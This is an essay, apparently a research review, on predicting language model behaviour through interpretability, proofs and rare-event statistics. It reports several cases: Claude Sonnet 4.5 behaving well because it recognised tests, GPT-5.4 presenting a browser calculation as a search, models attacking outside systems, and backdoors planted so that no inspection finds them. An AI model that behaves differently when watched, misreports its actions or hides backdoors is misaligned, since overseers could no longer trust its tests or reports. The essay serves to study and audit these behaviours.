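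Replacing Texas with California tested a prediction about an altered model. Predicting the unaltered model's answer about Oakland doesn't require a graph, since anyone who has seen the model name a few capitals would guess Sacramento. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work that also concerns altered models. It tries to predict whether changing a feature will steer the model, based on that feature's connections to later parts of the network.

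The same researchers came closer to an ordinary forecast with a rhyming poem. After a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Changing these features affected the last word only when the change was made at the line break. Someone reading them could have narrowed down the last word several words in advance. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and the forecast covers only one line.

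The method also leaves most of the model unexplained. It gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graph includes "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. The replacement model also copies the original model's attention patterns, so the method doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Circuit tracing can therefore explain parts of an answer and predict the effects of some interventions, but it can't show that a behaviour is absent.

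### Proofs that shorten with understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to use explanations of how a model works to prove guarantees about its performance. They trained small transformers, each with one attention layer, to read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers, each between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but no one could do this for a language model.

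An explanation makes a shorter proof possible. These models attend mostly to the largest number and copy it to the output. A researcher who knows this can work out how much the other numbers could interfere in the worst case without checking every combination of them. The number of cases then grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power, and for a vocabulary of 64 the cube is about 262,000. Even shorter proofs keep only the main pattern in a grid of weights and treat the rest as an error of limited size.

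These unexplained remainders weaken the guarantee. For example, suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and the explanation leaves out ten small effects, each of which could raise or lower the lead by 1 point. Ten independent random changes would typically add up to about 3 points, so the model would usually be right. But a proof must allow for all ten lowering the lead, by a total of 10 points, so it can't guarantee the answer.

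Gross and colleagues applied 102 proof strategies to 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise with no apparent structure, because the allowances for it compound from one part of the model to the next. A large language model has far more parts, so the problem would presumably be much worse.

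These proofs cover all of a model's inputs, including strange ones, so a proof of 95% accuracy means that at most 5% of inputs can produce errors. But the proofs don't identify which inputs those are, and the models studied only compared numbers.

### Estimates that don't rely on samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is working on estimates that are derived from a network's weights and need not come with a proof. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wants. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rules out, for example, concluding that a network's average error is low because its error on 100 random inputs was low.

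Many of ARC's methods express an estimate as a combination of terms that, as far as anyone can tell, are uncorrelated. In the example of the ten small effects, such a method could give a likely total of about 3 points, where a proof has to allow for 10. The estimate is much more useful than the proof's bound if the terms really are unrelated, but a deceptive model might contain parts that work together. Winer notes that checking each neuron for deception would fail, because deception would depend on how the parts interact. The parts therefore have to be both simple and unable to coordinate.

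One of ARC's best results is an algorithm that estimates a simple layered network's average output over random inputs. It needs less computation than sampling to reach a given precision. With sampling, ten times the precision takes about 100 times as many runs. But the algorithm is accurate only on average across untrained networks, whose weights are random. Training adds structure to the weights, so the method is currently of little use for predicting what a trained language model will do. ARC still needs ways to detect this structure as it forms, and to handle the kind of inputs ChatGPT receives rather than random numbers. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe without seeing an example of one.

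### Google DeepMind and Anthropic lower their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks. The team was disappointed with the ambitious work, including its own, but doesn't think everyone should abandon it. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead.

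Several of the team's reasons apply particularly to long-run behaviour. Most existing methods work poorly on large models that use tools, hold long conversations and write long chains of thought, all of which complicate the process a researcher has to explain. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking activity down into features, still leave a significant error that shows no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a part, so an experiment may wrongly suggest that the part was unimportant.

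The team had also predicted that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would hold up better than ordinary ones on inputs unlike the training data. This was mostly false. This result is fairly direct evidence against assuming that a more interpretable description will also generalize better, though it concerns only one kind of description.

Their main example of success required little understanding of how the model works. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, partly because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activity as the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. A forecaster who had only the test results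 would have predicted almost no misbehaviour outside the tests. The intervention may have had side effects, so the rate in ordinary use may not be 8%, but the experiment showed that the 0% was not a reliable guide to it.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparing interpretability with methods that ignore the internals rewards high scores on a metric rather than understanding. For forecasting, though, the comparison seems right, because if someone can predict a model equally well from its outputs, knowing its internals hasn't helped. The objection is stronger when the comparison uses only familiar inputs, where an explanation has little chance to be useful. Nanda and colleagues accept a broader kind of test, in which researchers use a hypothesis about the internals to make a prediction that could turn out false. For instance, if a single direction in a model's activity controls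 refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, and now favours work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Anthropic has to investigate real incidents, such as attacks by its models on outside computer systems, which often requires knowing what happened inside the model at the time.

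The team has found it easier to translate internal activity into text than to explain the mechanisms completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One is trained to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model's internal activity sometimes represented the situation as a test when its output didn't mention one, and other methods supported this.

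The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. The critic of the pragmatic approach points out that the model writing them can hallucinate. Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its monitoring but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. These tools can make useful predictions by warning about a run in progress, but a model may be unsafe even if they find nothing suspicious.

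### Goodfire's case for legible neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that many researchers had misread the evidence when they concluded that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones (superposition). The most famous example was a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

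Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He credits better tools and newer models for the difference. He thinks many apparent mixtures of jobs come from neurons that extend an idea step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

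The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. Cammarata describes it as a rough pointer. A better test is whether a neuron's description predicts anything. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small networks, or experts.

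Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the second model wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. The researchers made a more impressive prediction on new inputs when they used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

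Both results predict the activity of neurons. Predicting whether an agent will delete a file also requires knowing how thousands of neurons act together, and what happens as their output returns to the model as input. Tigges and colleagues simplified the first problem by switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

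inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the largest model would need about 286 million neuron activations. Even if each had a perfect label, nobody could read them all, so the forecaster would need a way to summarize them without losing the exceptions. The Goodfire measurement also left out one expert that is always active. Once that is included, inneratom-ai found, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

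Research at Anthropic supports part of Cammarata's argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its existing automated description covers only what activates it and never mentions John. A reasonable description of when a neuron fires could therefore miss its effect.

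Other researchers were less convinced of the essay's significance. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure can be true even if most neurons have a recognizable job, since knowing each neuron's job doesn't explain how the network uses them. Nanda thought the work was interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

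His case therefore challenges only one of the DeepMind team's reasons for pessimism, the difficulty of finding readable parts. The difficulties of long runs, tools and many interacting parts remain. Lindsey's update, published after the essay, still prioritized nearer-term safety work over complete understanding.

### Which inputs the explanation has to handle

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues that Goodfire's results depend on which texts the researchers used. Early researchers in mechanistic interpretability promised to help people anticipate harmful behaviour. A theory that does this has to work in new situations, not just describe familiar ones. The reply suggests asking whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt does. By this standard, knowing that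 a neuron responds to Colorado adds little if the prompt already mentions Colorado.

The reply lists harder inputs to try, on which an explanation that works on encyclopedia articles could fail. For one, researchers would invent a random process with hidden states, show the model some observations from it, and ask for the next one. The model would have to learn a pattern that was never in its training data. Other suggestions include nonsense text, jailbreaks, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and the texts that developers use to shape a model's character, since training may have given these texts unusual influence.

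This objection is reasonable, but the reply reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions would fail. A neuron might have the same effect in a jailbreak as in a recipe. Park raised the same problem about future environments when arguing against relying on inspection, but in this case researchers can create at least some of the unfamiliar inputs and check whether the descriptions hold.

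### Finding no mechanism

Looking inside a model can reveal that it still has an ability that doesn't show in its outputs. Developers sometimes train models to forget dangerous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. Someone who saw only a poor test score might have claimed that the knowledge was gone. Amodei hoped that interpretability would reveal what dangerous knowledge models have, and this finding is a small step towards that.

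Showing that a model lacks a mechanism is much harder. If researchers search for signs of a secret goal and find none, the goal might still involve the part of the network that their explanation leaves out. In circuit tracing, that part includes the error nodes and the reasons for the attention patterns. In explanations based on neurons, it could include the weak activations that researchers switch off to make the rest easier to read. Researchers can learn little about a rare behaviour from a 2.9% rise in average loss, because a change that affects one text in a million hardly alters the average.

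The researchers may also have used the wrong inputs. An attribution graph contains only the features that are active on one prompt, so it leaves out any mechanism that only some other phrase activates. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use connected with tornadoes, which anyone who tried only a few ordinary passages could easily have missed. A long task can produce unusual inputs in many more ways.

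Failing to find a mechanism is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist when the search was more likely to find it. Let q be the chance that the search would find the mechanism if it existed, and suppose the search has no false positives. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the mechanism exists by 1 − q. If the mechanism had a 50% chance of existing before the search, a failed search lowers that to about 43% when q is 25%, and to about 5% when q is 95%.

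Researchers can estimate q by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. Nanda and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind as a good test of understanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI agents as the auditors. Agents that could read written descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's activity did better than agents using the baseline methods, and sometimes succeeded without the model's training data. Anthropic's fellows found that using neurons to compare a model before and after further training helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

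A high detection rate in such tests would make an audit that finds nothing in a similar model more convincing. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that ordinary training produces, especially if the auditors can compare the model with a copy from before the planting. And under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant some behaviours that no feasible inspection would find.

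### A contest between forecasters

A contest between two groups of forecasters could settle whether access to a model's internals helps people predict its behaviour. Both groups would have the same time, computing budget and record of the model's past outputs, but only one would have the weights and interpretability tools. Before anyone ran the model on the final tasks, both groups would publish probabilities for broad outcomes, such as whether it would refuse, deceive the user or take a forbidden action.

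The organizers would need to prevent the group with the weights from running the model to the end. They could let that group examine the model's activity on the opening prompt, then ask it to forecast what happens thousands of tokens later. The other group should see the opening prompt too, since otherwise the group with the weights might win just by reading it. The tasks should include both the kinds of unfamiliar material that testingthewaters proposed and long jobs in which the model uses tools.

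If the group with the weights won clearly on unfamiliar inputs, and again with other models, this would be strong evidence that knowing a model's internals helps researchers predict its behaviour. If it won only on familiar inputs, the explanations would be useful for monitoring but poor guides to new situations. A tie would show that current tools add little, though future ones might do better. The organizers could also include models with planted behaviours, ask both groups which behaviours were absent, and record every planted behaviour that each group wrongly ruled out.

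## What a sample of outputs says about rare behaviour

Forecasters who don't have a model's weights can sample its outputs and count how often a behaviour appears. This works well for common behaviours. For rare ones the count is often zero, and the forecaster needs to know which rates a count of zero rules out. Outputs that don't show the behaviour would also be useful if they held some hint of what will happen when far more people use the model.

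### What zero occurrences rule out

Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p of a model's outputs. The chance that n independent outputs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n clean outputs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The 95% refers to the method, because if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would be clean.

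In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three chatbots for short stories and practical advice, and looked for problems resolved by magic, divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. None of the 300 replies contained one. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The paper gives 1.2% because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. Each model wrote 100 replies, so the limit for any one of them is about 3%.

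A behaviour that occurs in 1% of uses would occur ten million times in a billion uses. Even a million outputs without the behaviour would be consistent with a rate of three in a million, or 3,000 occurrences in a billion uses. It would take three billion clean outputs to show that the rate is below one in a billion, and a behaviour with exactly that rate would still have a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a billion uses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore predicts that events nobody saw during development will become prominent after release.

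A sample with no instances of a behaviour is also poor evidence that a model cannot produce it. When Shigemura asked the same models directly for examples of magical or coincidental solutions, the models supplied examples in 75 of 90 trials.

### Independent draws from a fixed source

The formula raises 1 − p to the power n, which is correct only if every output is an independent draw from the same source. Shigemura used ten scenarios, each written as a story and as a request for advice, and gave these 20 prompts to each of the three models five times. If the behaviour depended entirely on the prompt, the 15 replies to each prompt would all show it or all lack it. The sample would be worth only 20 independent outputs, and the limit would be 14% instead of 1%. The correct limit is probably between these two figures.

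The limit also depends on the reader recognizing the behaviour whenever it occurs. Shigemura read all the replies alone and counted doubtful cases as clean. If a reader notices only half the occurrences, the limit doubles.

Even with independent outputs and a perfect reader, the limit holds only for the mix of inputs that produced the sample. Dependability engineers have long defined a failure rate for a system together with a probability distribution over the demands people make on it, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adopts this approach. Two people who use the same model for different work can therefore face different failure rates.

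### How close each query came

A reply either shows a behaviour or doesn't, so you can't tell from 1,000 clean replies which queries came close to producing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it will show the behaviour. Because chatbots choose tokens at random, a model may sometimes answer a request it usually refuses. Two queries that both got refusals might have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a trillion, and the first is much more informative about future trouble.

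The method starts by estimating this probability for each query in a sample. If the behaviour is writing one specific sentence, researchers can multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each of the sentence's tokens, which gives even tiny probabilities without repeated sampling. For broader behaviours, they have to generate many replies to each query.

The next step is to rank the queries by elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the value that one query in n exceeds. A sample of 1,000 queries gives a good estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but a developer who expects 100,000 queries needs to know Q(100,000).

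Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor. For example, suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds, and the exponent would shrink to 2.67 at n = 10,000 and 1.78 at n = 100,000. Q(100,000) would then be 10^(−1.78), or about one in 60. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behaviour, yet a typical set of 100,000 would contain a query that produces it about once in 60 tries.

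The justification comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of only three types. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where p is now a query's elicitation probability. The double logarithm stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so a forecast can never exceed 100%. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the share S of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially:

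ln S = aψ + b,

with a negative. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which is a straight line when plotted against ln n. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. The theory doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel is the right one of the three types. Their reason for choosing it is an analogy with the way a model's prediction error falls as training increases.

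### How the forecasts did

The Gumbel method was tested on four Claude models, with 100,000 computer-generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

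The Gumbel forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. So the method was usually informative, but its misses could be very large. Most of the probabilities were tiny, which makes large ratios more likely.

The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was about 1.5-fold, and 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time.

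The researchers also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, would make Claude choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. When no prompt in the sample had made Claude choose one, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. This was only slightly better than the bell-curve forecast, which was off by 0.18.

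Many tiny chances can add up to a high total risk, even if no single query is dangerous. The researchers' forecasts of the chance that a behaviour would occur at least once in up to 500,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

None of these simulated deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than the sample, whereas popular chatbots handle billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions requires only slightly more extrapolation, but small errors in the slope accumulate. In the example above, going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and the highest elicitation probability rises to about 45%. With only ten data points, the factor at each step could easily be 0.8 instead of two thirds, in which case the probability would reach only 9%.

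The method could also miss a behaviour whose cause is absent from ordinary queries, because extrapolation works when the worst queries are more extreme versions of ordinary ones. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour, the scores of 1,000 ordinary queries may show no sign of it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of this kind for 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests, but the forecasts covered a set only 2.3 times as large as the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the agent instead of the forecasting method. Its training procedure repeatedly splits the tasks into a small sample and a large set that stands in for deployment, and trains the agent so that its behaviour on the sample predicts its worst case in the large set.

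### Searching for rare cases or extrapolating to them

Another approach, importance sampling, is to make the behaviour more common in the sample and then correct the estimate. If p(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the altered sample, each occurrence counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a behaviour occurs only in texts that contain a certain word, which appears in one text in 100,000. A researcher could put the word in half of the sampled texts, so that each occurrence counts as 1/50,000. If the behaviour then occurs in 40% of the altered sample, its estimated rate in ordinary use is 0.4/50,000, or eight in a million.

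*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this with activation extrapolation, a method that doesn't need to find an example of the behaviour. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the internal activity near the output as a list of numbers for each run, and estimates how often such activity would fall in the region that produces the behaviour. The main version splits each list into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so the paper's 65,536 runs can yield up to about 4.3 billion combinations. If the two parts are also independent, these combinations give information about events as rare as one in a billion.

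The test used small transformers with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most probable next token, which happened for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. Importance sampling performed best, followed by activation extrapolation and then ordinary sampling.

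They nevertheless wanted better extrapolation methods, because a search can fail completely. For example, a model might compute SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the bits as random coin flips immediately gives a good estimate.

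Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same test again and found that the winner depends on how one scores mistakes. For a true rate p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton's score was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low, only 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu instead designed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

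They also built a new estimator, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It starts with simulated internal activity, keeps the cases that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that bias.

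The new method can simulate activity that no actual text would produce, and Parulekar and Liu say it doesn't certify that a model is safe. At one in a billion, even the "true" rates are based on only about four occurrences. Both studies deal with single tokens from tiny models, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could estimate the chance that an agent will deceive its user during a long task.

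Importance sampling has been more immediately useful for ordinary mistakes. Measuring an error rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of 1% of its value normally takes about 100 million outputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures follow systematic patterns, so a program can use a small number of runs to learn which inputs are prone to failure and then concentrate on those. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. The method works by causing many failures during the test, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out is a drawback when the behaviour is dangerous.

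### Current models, and prompts made from random numbers

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a similar series of rounds in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, testing 10 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method, RARETRAP, requires only a model's replies. They looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens and, in the open models, extreme repetition, both of which waste a great deal of computing power.

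To define a distribution of prompts, the researchers converted 200 random numbers into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, and replaced each point with the nearest token. In each round, RARETRAP kept the 10% of prompts with the longest replies and generated variations whose replies were at least as long. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. About a third of the prompts in the final round produced replies that reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a reply that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This estimate took 3,700 evaluations. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about one such reply in the same number of evaluations. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimated probability was 1.3%.

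With the same surrogate, the estimates for the 10 open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In four cases, the researchers checked the method against ordinary sampling, and the averages of repeated runs agreed within its margin of error. The researchers make no claim about the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

### A rate belongs to its inputs

In two cases, changing the surrogate while keeping the same model changed the estimated rate more than 50-fold. Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings, but to only 0.9% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of extreme repetition fell from 5% to 0.09% when the researchers replaced one small surrogate with another.

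The main objection to forecasting from samples is that a rate holds for the inputs sampled, and people may later send very different ones. Suppose a model misbehaves on half of all prompts of an unusual type, which makes up one prompt in a million. The rate of misbehaviour is then one in two million. If someone publicises this type of prompt and its share grows to one in a thousand, the rate rises a thousandfold. Sampling more of the earlier inputs would have given a more precise estimate of the old rate but wouldn't have revealed this increase. Jones and colleagues didn't test such shifts, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

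Eshra and colleagues accept that their figures don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. They call the figures "controlled reference measures" and defend them as a way to compare models on the same prompts. Their results give some support to this use. With either of two surrogates, Qwen3.8-27B was more likely than Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to write overlong replies and less likely to repeat itself, though one of the differences was small. A developer could also use a fixed set of prompts to check whether a repair had worked.

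The rate of a behaviour on one distribution of inputs can also limit its rate on another. If no input becomes more than k times as common as in the test distribution, the behaviour can't become more than k times as common either. A rate of one in a billion would then rise to at most one in a million even if some inputs became 1,000 times as common. This is one reason to estimate probabilities that seem too small to matter. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a test distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might later receive. But an attacker can send one particular prompt every time, which could make k extremely large. Only verifying the model's behaviour on every possible input would remove the dependence on k, and nobody can do that for a large language model.

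### Forecasts compared with real use

A company can measure how much ordinary users' inputs change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. A separate model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast, and later graded real conversations with the new model in the same way.

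According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real system. Without those differences, the largest error due to changed conversations would have been about 2.5-fold.

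Much older conversations were less useful for forecasting, but not useless. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent conversations. These shifts are mild compared with those in RARETRAP, and the forecasts covered only chats, not agents with new tools. Replaying real conversations makes a model less likely to recognize a test and behave unusually well.

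The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It beat the baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and the revised ones after it, but before anyone on the team had seen the results.

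They also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations and found none. The 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the frequency of any one kind at about 0.0004%. They were more cautious, assuming that their audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only after ten occurrences and allowing for up to ten undiscovered kinds, which raised the limit to about 0.003%.

Nearly all the behaviours in these forecasts were common enough to count, at rates from about one to a few hundred per 100,000 replies. The forecasts therefore tested whether a rate carries over to new conversations, but not whether rates can be extrapolated to behaviours missing from the sample. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation, but only on queries from the same source. A developer would have to test whether extrapolated rates carry over to new conversations to find out how far extrapolation can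 be trusted in practice.

Before a release, the developer could replay a million conversations and publish extreme-value forecasts for behaviours that appeared rarely or never, along with the guess that the previous model's rates will continue. After 100 million real conversations, a behaviour with a rate of one in ten million should have appeared about ten times. A grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so people would have to check what it flags. The developer should report results for attackers and ordinary users separately, and score the forecasts on a much larger replay of old conversations as well. If the forecasts failed on that replay, the extrapolation or the simulation would be at fault. If they succeeded there but failed in real use, the likely cause would be a change in what people asked.

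## How stated limits of language models have fared

A sample of outputs can show that a behaviour is rare, but not that a model is incapable of it. Researchers have nevertheless published many claims about what language models cannot do, some based on proofs and others on tests. Several are old enough to check against the models of 2026.

### A fixed number of steps

A transformer processes all the positions in a text at once within each layer, but it runs the layers one after another. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of computation to produce each token, whether the prompt has ten words or 100,000, though a longer prompt adds work to each round.

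Theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The circuits may include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of bits in its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits. They need majority gates because attention takes averages.

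Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a prompt lists n rearrangements of the cups. Following the ball one rearrangement at a time is easy, but most experts believe that no circuit of fixed depth can find its final position for every n. They believe the same about deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. Nobody has proved either belief, or even that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input's length. If the two were equal, the theorem would exclude none of these problems.

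The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length. One layer could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, the next could combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eighteen such layers could combine 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, rearrangements. So a deep enough model could in principle solve the puzzle at every length that fits in its context window, though it might never learn this method in training.

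### How a chain of thought lifts the limit

A model that writes a token and reads it back gets another full set of rounds. In the cup puzzle, it can write down the ball's position after each rearrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this helps as the number of written steps grows:

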